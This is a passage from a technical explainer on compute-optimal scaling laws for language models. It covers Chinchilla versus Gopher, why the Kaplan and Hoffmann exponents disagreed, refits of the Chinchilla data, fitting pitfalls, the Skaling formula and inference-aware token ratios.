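The improvement was also broad. Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and lower in only four. On BIG-bench, it scored lower on only four tasks. Its average MMLU score exceeded the roughly 63% that professional forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023, more than a year later. Chinchilla also beat the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG on LAMBADA and on most of the common-sense tests that both models took. Because it is a quarter of Gopher's size, it needs about a quarter of the compute per generated token.

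Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the perplexity result. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include parts of the test text. Such overlap is less of a concern for MMLU and BIG-bench.

This is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its budget. It is much weaker evidence for 20 as the exact ratio, and the parametric formula shows why. With the more precise constants, it gives the following losses above the floor E:

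| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty (nats) | Data penalty (nats) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.053 | 0.221 | 0.274 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.227 |
| Best split by the formula | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.103 | 0.122 | 0.225 |

Gopher's problem is that its data penalty is four times its size penalty, as its row shows. Chinchilla cuts the predicted loss by 0.047 nats, and a 40-billion-parameter model would have cut it by only another 0.002. Predicted loss changes so little near its minimum that training one model there gives very little evidence of where the minimum is. DeepMind would probably have beaten Gopher with any model of 40 to 70 billion parameters.

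The comparison was not perfectly controlled either. By the 6ND estimate, Chinchilla used 17% more compute than Gopher, though by the formula this lowers the loss by only about 0.005 nats. More seriously, DeepMind had improved its training methods since Gopher. Chinchilla used AdamW, a newer version of Gopher's optimizer, and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training. It also had a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text. The first two changes clearly lowered the loss when Hoffmann and colleagues tested them on a 680-million-parameter model. Some of Chinchilla's lead must come from these changes in training, but measuring how much would require a Gopher-sized model trained the new way.

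A smaller experiment in the same paper compared two models that differed in almost nothing but the split between parameters and tokens, though its budget of 10^21 FLOPs was about 1/600 of Gopher's. For that budget, the formula of Kaplan and colleagues gives an optimum of about 4.7 billion parameters, and the envelope estimate gives about 2.9 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model of 4.74 billion parameters and one of 2.80 billion, with the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The larger model was trained on roughly 7 tokens per parameter and the smaller on roughly 21, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

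Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that Chinchilla and Gopher were their only two comparable runs at large scale, with no tests at sizes in between. They also note that they assumed the best model size follows a power law in compute, although their data showed some curvature. Straight lines fitted to the first, middle and last third of the envelope give different projections, and the curve bends toward smaller models at high compute. If this continues, even their estimates of the best model size are too large for the biggest compute budgets.

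The runs behind the estimates also covered less than one pass over the data, so they don't show how to train when text runs short and has to be repeated. Chinchilla's own 1.4 trillion training tokens already included some repetition, with about 1.2 passes over the web pages in MassiveText and 3.4 over Wikipedia.

### A check on another dataset

A year later the chip company Cerebras tested the ratio on different text. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023), in *Cerebras-GPT*, trained seven models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. Before settling on a ratio, they tried several with models of 111, 256 and 590 million parameters. All three did best between 20 and 30 tokens per parameter.

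Loss hardly changed between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter, and most of the variation was within the roughly 0.35% by which repeated runs at this scale differ. These experiments are as compatible with 25 or 30 tokens per parameter as with 20.

Dey and colleagues then trained all seven models at about 20 tokens per parameter and fitted a curve of loss against compute. A curve fitted to the models up to 6.7 billion parameters predicted the loss of the 13-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. This shows that loss is predictable when the ratio is held constant, but not that 20 is the best ratio, since no other ratio was tested in these runs.

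They needed models with other ratios for this, so they used Pythia, a family of public models all trained on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile. The smaller Pythia models have far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and their losses are well above the Cerebras curve at the same compute. The gap narrows steadily as the models get larger and the ratio falls. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters and 25 tokens per parameter, is only 0.3% above the curve. Pythia also differs from Cerebras-GPT in its architecture and tokenizer, but the steady trend within one family is hard to explain by anything except the ratio. None of the Pythia models had fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, so the comparison doesn't show how loss changes below that ratio.

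Dey and colleagues also used the IsoFLOP curves in the Chinchilla paper to estimate how much the loss rises when the ratio is not optimal. At equal compute, using 40 tokens per parameter instead of 20 raises the loss by about 0.3%, and using 80 raises it by about 1.1%. These percentages seemed to depend only on the ratio, not on the compute budget. Being off by a factor of two therefore raises the loss very little, which helps explain why a rough rule has been so useful.

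Researchers still use 20 tokens per parameter as a standard unit for the length of a training run. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses this unit but warns that the best ratio for its own models and data may differ, because the rule comes from a different model family, optimizer, tokenizer and mix of text.

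## Why did the two studies disagree?

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.50 and attributed the difference to the learning-rate schedule. Two later studies explained it differently. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to the embedding parameters that Kaplan and colleagues left out of their count. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated the Kaplan experiment and found three causes: uncounted compute in the last layer, an overly long learning-rate warmup, and optimizer settings that did not suit small models.

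All of these errors affect small models far more than large ones. An allocation exponent is the slope of a line, so an error at one end changes the exponent.

### Losses read before the end of a run

A high learning rate moves the parameters quickly toward good values but then keeps them from settling, so the loss drops further once the rate comes down. Kaplan and colleagues lowered the rate along a cosine curve that reached zero only at the end of their 131-billion-token runs, and they used losses from partway through these runs to estimate the results of shorter training. After 10 billion tokens, the rate had fallen by less than 1.5%, while a run planned for that length would have lowered it almost to zero. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that short training therefore looked worse than it was, which made it seem best to use most new compute for larger models.

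The error can raise the exponent only if it shrinks as budgets grow. At small budgets, it would make a smaller model trained for longer look like the best choice. At large budgets, the apparent best choice would be about right because runs would get closer to the end of the schedule. The apparent best size would then grow faster with budget than the true one.

Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a badly matched learning-rate schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the exponent. Porian and colleagues found that, at budgets like those of the 2020 study, the best run never used more than 10 billion tokens. The learning rate had therefore barely decayed in nearly all the runs that mattered, so it is unlikely that the resulting error shrank much with scale. When they gave each run its own cosine schedule, the exponent fell only from 0.60 to 0.57. They later got 0.50 with no learning-rate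 decay.

Pearce and Song ran a similar check on five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters including embeddings. They got an exponent of 0.46 when they used one cosine schedule per model, as in the 2020 study. The exponent rose to 0.49 when they trained each model for six different lengths, each with its own schedule. If schedules explained the disagreement, the exponent should have fallen, although a difference of 0.03 means little with so few models.

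Porian and colleagues found that learning-rate decay lowered the loss substantially, including at their larger budgets. But decay isn't needed to find the right split between parameters and data, and omitting it roughly halved the compute used in their scaling experiments, because one long run can supply results for many budgets.

### The missing vocabulary table

Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters. This turned out to be closer to the actual cause of the disagreement. In models that small, the embedding table can hold most of the parameters.

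The smallest and largest models that Porian and colleagues trained have widths of 96 and 1,504, and both have a vocabulary of 50,432 tokens. Suppose that we count one vocabulary table among each model's parameters, and that 20 training tokens per parameter is then the best ratio for both.

| | Smallest model | Largest model | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters without the table | 0.33 million | 826 million | 2,500 times |
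| The table | 4.84 million | 76 million | 16 times |
| Parameters with the table | 5.17 million | 902 million | 174 times |
| Training tokens | 103 million | 18 billion | 174 times |

With the embedding table included, parameters and tokens both grow by a factor of 174, and compute grows by 174², or about 30,000. The allocation exponent is therefore exactly 0.5. Without the table, parameters in the same two runs appear to grow by a factor of 2,500 and compute by 2,500 × 174, or about 435,000. The exponent becomes log 2,500 / log 435,000, or about 0.60.

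Leaving out the table also changes which run looks best for a given compute budget. If depth grows in step with width, adding 1% to the smallest model's counted parameters adds only 0.38% to its full size, because the table grows more slowly than the rest. The researcher's compute estimate still rises by 1%, so adding tokens looks like a better use of compute than enlarging the network. If both loss exponents, α and β, are one third, the apparent optimum gives the smallest model about 19 times too many tokens and the largest only 1.2 times too many. The best number of tokens then seems to grow 11 times instead of 174, and the exponent for parameters rises to 0.77.

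Pearce and Song worked this out for the whole range of sizes. Let M be the number of parameters without embeddings. In a network of fixed proportions, M grows as the cube of the width, while the table grows only as the width itself, or as M^(1/3). From the list of models in the Chinchilla paper they fitted

N = M + 47,491 × M^(1/3)

where N includes the embeddings. They put this into the Chinchilla loss formula and solved for the best M at each level of compute, also counted without embeddings. The answer is not a power law. With constants from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the local exponent is about 0.76 for the tiniest models, climbs to about 0.98 near M = 2 million, and then falls toward 0.51. It is still about 0.85 near M = 10 million, where the table accounts for half the total.

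To imitate the 2020 study, "Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws" simulated training curves for 20 models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, excluding embeddings. It then fitted a straight line on log-log axes through the compute-optimal points. The slope, which is the exponent relating optimal model size to compute, was 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones. The simulation needed only published information, but it assumed that a loss formula fitted to models of about 70 million parameters and more also holds for models with under a thousand. Five tiny models trained for the paper give that assumption some support, with an exponent of 0.49 when embeddings were counted and 0.74 when they were not.

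### Changing one thing at a time

Porian and colleagues trained models of 16 sizes on two web text datasets, in more than 900 runs. They started with the 2020 study's batch size, schedule and method of counting parameters, then corrected its choices one after another.

| Set-up | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| As in the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
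| Warmup shortened as well | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Decay matched to each run as well | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimizer tuned by model size, decay removed | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The last layer converts the network's internal numbers into one score for each token in the vocabulary. In many models, apparently including those of Kaplan and colleagues, it reuses the embedding table. Looking up a token in the table at the start takes almost no computation, but multiplying by the whole table at the end takes a significant amount. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N, which also left this multiplication out of C. As a result, their count omits 94% of the parameters used in computation for the smallest model in the earlier example, and 8% for the largest.

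Training usually starts with a warmup, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. In the 2020 study, the warmup took 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, regardless of model size. A 5-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would finish training less than 7% of the way through the warmup. Small models therefore needed far more text than they should have just to get past it. Once budgets were large enough for that, the best number of tokens grew slowly, and most of the added compute seemed to go to larger models. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

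Warmup is part of the learning-rate schedule, so on a generous reading Hoffmann and colleagues were partly right to attribute the disagreement to the schedule. But they varied only the decay in their supporting experiment, and later researchers took them to mean decay.

Optimizer settings were one reason for the disagreement. With batches of half a million tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues found better settings through 642 short runs. They cut the batch to about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model, raised it to 1.3 million for the largest, and used higher learning rates for smaller models. For small batches, they also had to change the optimizer's β₂ setting so that it averaged noisy gradients over more steps.

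For this last correction, they tuned the settings on runs of 20 tokens per parameter, which might have favoured the answer they then found. To check, they used the same tuning data to estimate how ideal settings for every ratio would have changed the exponent. It moved by less than 0.032, and away from the 2020 value.

On RefinedWeb, the best ratio ranged from 8 to 1,536 tokens per parameter under the original set-up and from 14 to 16 after the corrections. Extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute, the corrected law predicts an optimal model size within 15% of Chinchilla's. The two datasets gave similar exponents at every stage, so a difference in training text probably didn't cause the original disagreement.

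The errors were hard to notice in 2020 because they nearly cancelled in the curve of best loss against compute. The long warmup and large batches made small models look worse than they were, while leaving the last layer out of the compute count made them seem to use less compute. When Porian and colleagues plotted this curve before and after their corrections, the two versions almost overlapped. So Kaplan and colleagues could predict loss well from compute even though they got the split between parameters and data wrong.

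### Where the two accounts differ

Kaplan and colleagues got an exponent of 0.88 from their runs at a fixed batch size, and their batch-size correction lowered it to the published 0.73. Porian's first row is well above 0.73 because Porian and colleagues set out to explain the 0.88, while Pearce and Song set out to explain the 0.73.

The two figures are quite consistent. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the long warmup and the incomplete compute count, they got an exponent of 0.72. The 2020 batch correction evidently had much the same effect as proper tuning.

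Pearce and Song can account for all of the remaining drop, from about 0.72 to 0.50, by counting embeddings, whereas Porian and colleagues attribute a good part of it to warmup. Porian and colleagues have the stronger evidence because they trained models at roughly the compute of the 2020 study, about a thousand times more than Pearce and Song used, and saw the exponent fall by 0.10 when they shortened the warmup. But they always corrected the count first, so their experiments do not show how much the warmup would have mattered on its own.

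An independent experiment supports the simpler account, at least for shallow networks. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers with only 100 tokens of context. Using the same learning-rate schedule, they found that parameters and tokens grew at nearly the same rate when embeddings were counted, but that the exponent for parameters was 0.74 when they were not. They suggest that schedules may matter more in deeper models. Their fit is rough, though, since the exponents for parameters and tokens without embeddings add up to 1.13, when they should add up to about 1.

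The two 2024 studies agree that the difference in counting is the largest single cause of the disagreement, that learning-rate decay is unnecessary for finding the compute-optimal split, and that small models need their own learning rates. In Pearce and Song's experiments, using one learning rate for all five models gave an exponent of 0.58 even with embeddings counted, compared with 0.49 when each model used its best rate.

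Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, put even more emphasis on tuning. They fitted loss formulas to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they saw no scaling law. They needed 256 to get an accurate one. They also counted parameters in six ways, all of which gave a reasonable fit. This does not contradict the other studies, because Lourie and colleagues tested how well a formula predicts loss, and a formula can predict loss equally well under several counts while implying a different split under each.

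### One set of runs, three exponents

A 2026 experiment on an unusual kind of model shows how large that difference can be. Spiking networks pass on-or-off signals between their units instead of graded numbers, which could save energy on specialised chips. Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, trained such models at four compute budgets, from 3 × 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs. Their models have separate vocabulary tables for input and output, which together hold between 15% and 67% of the parameters. They analysed the same runs under three counts:

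| What N includes | Allocation exponent | Tokens per parameter, smallest to largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neither table, as in the 2020 study | 0.75 | 25.1 to 4.7 |
| The output table only | 0.62 | 9.2 to 4.1 |
| Both tables | 0.56 | 4.9 to 3.5 |

The straight lines fit equally well under all three counts, so the quality of the fit was no help in choosing among them. A reader comparing the 0.75 with Chinchilla's 0.50 might have concluded that spiking networks need a different split from ordinary transformers.

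Four budgets are too few to estimate the exponent precisely. When Saunders and colleagues left out one budget at a time, the exponent ranged from 0.53 to 0.62 with both tables counted. That range of 0.09 is still only about half the gap of 0.19 between the highest and lowest exponents in the table. Pearce and Song recommend that scaling studies report total parameters, which Saunders and colleagues used as their main count.

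## How far can a fitted law be trusted?

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best model size in three ways, and their fitted loss formula gave a much smaller model than the other two methods. Besiroglu and colleagues showed that a fitting error caused the discrepancy. Their refit agrees with the other two methods, but it also shows that a few hundred training runs determine the best split between parameters and data only loosely.

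### Refitting the Chinchilla data

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data from a figure in the Chinchilla paper. The position of each dot gives a training run's model size and compute, and its colour gives the final loss to within about 0.01 nats. They extracted 245 of the more than 400 runs, set aside five with unusually high losses, and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
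|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The change in the data exponent has the largest effect, because β is now slightly larger than α and the allocation exponent a = β / (α + β) therefore rises from 0.46 to 0.51.

A fitting program adjusts the constants step by step and stops when further steps barely reduce the error. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them. This made every improvement look tiny, so the program stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the lead authors confirmed the mistake.

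The same mistake made the confidence interval too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues measured uncertainty by repeating the fit on random selections of the runs, but each repeat also stopped early, close to where it started. The results therefore hardly varied, and the 80% interval for the allocation exponent was only 0.001 wide, compared with about 0.05 in the refit. Since uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, an interval of 0.001 would have required about 600,000 runs.

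For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs, C / 6 is 9.6 × 10^22. The new constants give

G = (0.3478 × 482 / (0.3658 × 2,085))^(1 / 0.7136) ≈ 0.12

and 9.6 × 10^22 raised to the power 0.5126 is about 6.0 × 10^11. Multiplying the two gives 72 billion parameters, which leaves 1.33 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter. This is almost exactly the split that DeepMind chose for Chinchilla.

### What a wrong split costs

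The refitted formula also gives the price of missing the optimum. The table keeps Gopher's budget fixed and changes only the split.

| Model size | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss (nats) | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times too small | 18 billion | 5.3 trillion | 0.019 | 48% |
| Half the best size | 36 billion | 2.7 trillion | 0.005 | 16% |
| Best | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0 | 0% |
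| Twice the best size | 144 billion | 0.66 trillion | 0.005 | 16% |
| Four times too large | 289 billion | 0.33 trillion | 0.020 | 49% |

The last column compares each run with one that reaches the same loss on less compute by using the best split between parameters and data. With the best split, the loss above the floor falls as C^−0.178, where 0.178 is αβ / (α + β), and at this budget it is 0.157 nats. A model four times too large for the same budget ends 0.177 nats above the floor, which a run with the best split would reach with 51% of the compute.

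The last row is close to Gopher. Its predicted loss is only 1% above the best possible for its compute, yet the bad split wastes almost half of that compute. Even with the best split, loss falls so slowly as compute grows that closing a small gap takes a lot more compute.

This makes the optimum hard to find, and missing it can waste a lot of compute. An error of a factor of two in model size changes the loss by only 0.005 nats, which is less than the precision of the recovered data, but it wastes 16% of the compute. For budgets of 10^26 FLOPs or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10^26 FLOPs, that means a model of between 650 billion and 2 trillion parameters. If the best ratio were 40 and a developer chose 4, the developer would waste 37% of the compute, according to the formula.

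### Which errors matter

The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues set aside had the fewest tokens per parameter, below 0.4, and losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar compute. It is unclear why their losses were so high. Leaving them out is reasonable, since no developer would choose such a split, but it has a large effect on the fit. Including them raises β to 0.452. Besiroglu and colleagues report a best ratio of 25.6 tokens per parameter for this fit, but at Gopher's budget their printed constants give 123 billion parameters and about 6 tokens per parameter. Czech and colleagues fitted the formula to 217 Chinchilla runs below 10^21 FLOPs, and their constants also give about 6.

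Leaving out five of the 245 runs can therefore change the recommended ratio by a factor of three. Choosing the wrong ratio has a smaller effect on efficiency. Even if the fit to all 245 runs were correct, training a 72-billion-parameter model would waste only about 10% of the compute.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested a different weakness, the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts, which they had found to be ambiguous. They deliberately altered the counts and refitted the formula after each change, again leaving out the five unusual runs.

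Multiplying every parameter count by the same number does little harm. If all the counts are double their true values, the fitted ratio falls to about 10 tokens per counted parameter, but it stays nearly constant as compute grows. A developer who counts parameters the same way would still build about the same model. Random errors in the counts also leave the trend roughly flat, but they raise the ratio and make it much less certain.

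Adding the same number to every parameter count does more damage, because it changes small counts by a far larger proportion than large ones. Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters, when the smallest model had 42 million. Subtracting 40 million makes the models appear to span a much wider range of sizes, so the same fall in loss is spread over a larger apparent increase in size and the fitted α drops to 0.20. Adding 40 million does the opposite and raises α to 0.48. With β at about 0.37, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters would halve with every tenfold increase in compute if α were 0.20, and rise by more than a third if α were 0.48.

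Stretching or compressing the range of model sizes directly has a similar effect. The ratio appears to fall with compute if the counts overstate the sizes of large models and understate those of small ones, and to rise if they do the reverse.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can rely on Chinchilla's advice, and their results support this for the ambiguity they found, which changed the parameter counts by at most 15%. But damaging errors also happen in practice, and Kaplan and colleagues made one by leaving out the embedding table. Schaeffer and colleagues also varied only the parameter counts, so their study could not reveal problems with the choice of runs or with the formula.

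### Parabolas that miss the lowest point

Researchers can estimate the best model size without a formula for the whole loss surface by fitting a parabola to each IsoFLOP curve. But Czech and colleagues showed that the parabola can miss the curve's lowest point even when the losses contain no noise.

Let x be the logarithm of model size, measured from the best size. At fixed compute, the Chinchilla formula becomes

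L = E + P × e^(−αx) + Q × e^(βx)

where P and Q are the size and data penalties at the best split. If α and β are equal, the curve has the same shape on both sides. If α is larger, the loss rises faster toward small models than toward large ones. A parabola is always symmetric, so its lowest point shifts toward the gentler side.

With the exponents from the Chinchilla paper, the shift is small. Sampling models from half to twice the best size makes the estimated number of tokens 0.3% too low, and sampling from a sixteenth to sixteen times that size makes it about 5% too low. When α is three times β, the errors are 1.7% and 23%. For a given sampling range, the percentage error is the same at every budget, so the allocation exponent is still correct, but all the recommended models are too large by the same factor.

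Even when α and β are equal, errors arise if the sampled models are not centred on the best size, which nobody knows in advance. If a researcher centres each curve on three times the best number of tokens, a narrow range, from half to twice the centre, misses the optimum and gives the largest error. A wider range reduces this error but increases the one from unequal exponents, so no width avoids both errors.

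The worst case is when the centre of the samples drifts as budgets grow, because the fitted exponent is then wrong and the error grows the further the law is extrapolated. In simulations that combined drift with very unequal exponents, the estimated number of tokens was off by up to 35%. Czech and colleagues found signs of off-centre and drifting samples in the published curves for Chinchilla, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama 3.

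Meta trained Llama 3 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. Parabolas fitted to Meta's published points reproduced Meta's own exponent for tokens, 0.537. For that training budget, however, they overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60% compared with a direct fit of the loss formula to the same points, which implies a model nearly 40% too small. Training a model of that size on that many tokens would waste an estimated 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million (90% interval $0.4 million to $2.9 million).

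This estimate assumes that the direct fit is correct. That has some support, since the two methods nearly agreed once Czech and colleagues removed off-centre points and budgets whose curves were almost flat. But when they simulated Llama 3 with narrow sampling and a steadily drifting centre, the waste was only 0.2%, so the real data must have been irregular in ways the simulation did not capture.

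They propose an easier way to fit the whole loss formula. Once α and β are fixed, E, A and B follow from an ordinary linear regression, which has an exact solution, so the program searches over only two numbers instead of five. The five-number search is difficult because changing A or B barely affects the fit, while a small change in α or β affects it greatly. In one of their examples, the error surface curved 3.5 × 10^11 times more sharply in its steepest direction than in its flattest, and the two-number search reduced this ratio to 11. The five-number search also works well if the program starts from many different points and runs to completion.

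Czech and colleagues compared the methods on thousands of simulated experiments with noisy losses, unequal exponents and drifting centres. The largest error in the allocation exponent was 716% for the parabola method, 44% for the procedure in the Chinchilla paper (run to completion) and 34% for the two-number search. The conditions were deliberately hard, with as few as two compute budgets and four models at each. Still, the results show that a better fitting method cannot make up for too few data points.

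### Is the formula itself right?

All of these corrections assume that the Chinchilla formula describes the loss correctly. It adds a size penalty to a data penalty, which implies that enlarging a model lowers the loss by the same amount however much text the model sees. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this is not what happens. In their data, a larger model helps more when there is more text to train it on. They add one exponent, k, to account for this:

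L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. When k is below 1, reducing the size term by a given amount lowers the loss less when the data term is large. A big network with too little text therefore gains little from getting bigger. Kaplan and colleagues had used a similar outer exponent in their formula for models and datasets of limited size, but their exponent also set how fast the loss fell with more data.

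Videau and colleagues tested the formula on 404 runs from the earlier Farseer study and on 134 runs of their own. They held back the runs with the largest models or the most tokens, fitted both formulas to the rest, and compared the average prediction errors.

| Held-out runs | Chinchilla formula | Skaling formula |
|---|---|---|
| Farseer, larger models | 1.48% | 0.47% |
| Farseer, more tokens | 1.98% | 0.88% |
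| Farseer, far beyond both | 2.46% | 2.31% |
| Own runs, larger models | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| Own runs, more tokens | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| Own runs, far beyond both | 5.17% | 0.70% |

In most rows the error falls by a factor of two or three. These errors are for runs that neither formula was fitted to, so the improvement is not just the closer fit that an extra constant always gives on data already seen. A rival formula with nine constants mostly did worse than Skaling, though Videau and colleagues had trouble fitting them and may not have found the best values. The gain is less certain for the most distant runs. It is large in Videau and colleagues' own data, which has only three such runs, but almost disappears in the seven from Farseer.

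The new formula can also reduce the compute needed for scaling experiments. Videau and colleagues refitted both formulas using only small models trained for many different lengths and models of many different sizes trained briefly. On Farseer, this took about a tenth of the compute. The Skaling formula then predicted the most distant runs with an error of 1.5%, while the Chinchilla formula's error rose to almost 10%.

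The algebra for the best split stays the same, because the split that minimises the sum inside the brackets also minimises any positive power of it. But the fitted constants differ, which changes the recommended ratio. On the Farseer data, the best ratio at 2 × 10^25 FLOPs is about 380 tokens per parameter under the Chinchilla formula and between 20 and 40 under the Skaling formula. Videau and colleagues also estimated the best ratio from the local slopes of the loss, without assuming either formula, and found that it fell as compute grew, as the Skaling formula predicts. However, 2 × 10^25 FLOPs is nearly 5,000 times the compute of the largest run in the main Farseer grid, and on their own data the best ratio under the Skaling formula rises with compute. The result is a good reason to distrust the additive Chinchilla formula so far beyond the fitted data, but it does not provide a new general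 ratio.

On the original Chinchilla runs, the two formulas perform about equally well, and k is 0.77, compared with 0.31 to 0.45 in the other two datasets. Videau and colleagues suggest that training settings explain part of the difference. They chose the learning rate and batch size for each combination of model size and token count, and poor settings can hide the interaction between model size and token count.

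Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) have since found the same interaction independently, in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*. OpenEuroLLM is a European project to develop open language models. The group trained six sizes of model, from 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens, and searched for good learning rates and batch sizes for each combination of model size and token count. They fitted both formulas to the five smaller sizes and used them to predict the loss of the largest. The typical error was 0.0174 nats for the Chinchilla formula and 0.0056 for the Skaling formula, with k at 0.41.

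This is good evidence for the interaction, since the text and the research team were different. It is a weaker test of extrapolation, because the 1.7-billion-parameter model is less than twice the size of the next largest. Ajroldi and colleagues say it is unclear whether such laws hold at much larger scales.

### Extrapolating from very small models

Lourie and colleagues examined that question in small models. With thorough tuning, their fit to models of 4 to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss at 268 million, about eight times the largest size in the fit.

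Much of this accuracy came from learning-rate decay, which cut the squared prediction error on the largest model by 98%. Porian and colleagues had found decay unnecessary for choosing the split between parameters and data, but a developer who wants to predict the loss itself should include it.

Small models also need more tuning than large ones. When Lourie and colleagues picked settings at random, 7.9% of the choices at 4 million parameters came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Thorough searches are practical for small models because each run takes little compute. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, one run of a billion-parameter model takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs at 4 million.

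Even with tuning, a fitted law becomes less reliable further from its data. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on independent samples of their small runs, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, mainly because the estimates of the floor E varied widely. Small models' losses are far above the floor, so they provide little information about its value. But at large scales, the floor makes up most of the predicted loss.

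Larger experiments have this problem too. The fitted floor for the Farseer data is 0.45 nats with the Chinchilla formula and 0.03 with the Skaling formula. None of the runs came close enough to the floor to separate it from a penalty that shrinks very slowly, so Videau and colleagues do not take the lower figure to mean that text is almost perfectly predictable.

Uncertainty about the floor can even change which of two designs appears better. Lourie and colleagues compared transformers that normalise their internal numbers before each main operation with transformers that do so afterwards. Normalising first gave lower losses at every size they tested. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, the extrapolated curves crossed, and normalising afterwards appeared better at larger sizes. When both designs shared one floor, normalising first stayed ahead. They could not tell from the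 small runs which assumption was right, so they relied mainly on the comparison near the measured sizes and on the fact that normalising afterwards made the model harder to tune.

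## When is 20 tokens per parameter the wrong ratio?

The 20-to-1 rule is for spending a fixed training budget on a dense model, with an ordinary tokenizer and as much new text as the run can use. Many developers also pay to run the model after training, and they may use another tokenizer or a sparse design, or run out of new text. Each of these changes the best ratio, in some cases by a factor of ten or more.

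### Counting the cost of use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of use, about 2N operations per token, to the objective. Let I be the number of tokens the model will process for its users over its lifetime. The developer fixes the loss the model must reach and looks for the cheapest way to train and serve it:

minimise 6ND + 2NI, subject to L(N, D) = target loss

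A smaller model saves compute on both terms, while the extra text that makes up for its size adds only to the first. Under the Chinchilla formula, the two effects balance when

αA / N^α = (1 + I / 3D) × βB / D^β

Without users, I is zero and this is the Chinchilla condition. If the model serves three times as many tokens as it trains on, the bracket equals 2, and the developer should accept twice as high a ratio of size penalty to data penalty. The equations have no closed-form solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved them numerically.

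Take a model as good as a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style one, with 2 trillion tokens of expected use. The constants from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues give:

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOPs | Serving FLOPs | Total FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest to train | 13 billion | 260 billion | 20 | 2.0 × 10^22 | 5.2 × 10^22 | 7.2 × 10^22 |
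| Cheapest overall | 6.1 billion | 740 billion | 121 | 2.7 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 5.1 × 10^22 |

The smaller model takes a third more compute to train but saves 29% overall. For the same case, Sardana and colleagues recommended 7 billion parameters and calculated a 17% saving. They used the original Chinchilla constants, which already favour long training, so training a smaller model for longer gained less.

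The number of operations is also a poor measure of financial cost. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach about 50% of their peak speed in training but only 1% when generating text, because a model produces its output one token at a time. They found that a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the standard Chinchilla split and serving 2 trillion tokens uses only 1.3% more compute than the most compute-efficient model of equal quality, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

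Developers have trained models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) lists Llama 3 70B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, and OLMo-7B, trained on 2.46 trillion. Those totals work out to about 214 tokens per parameter for Llama 3 70B and 351 for OLMo-7B. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was also trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

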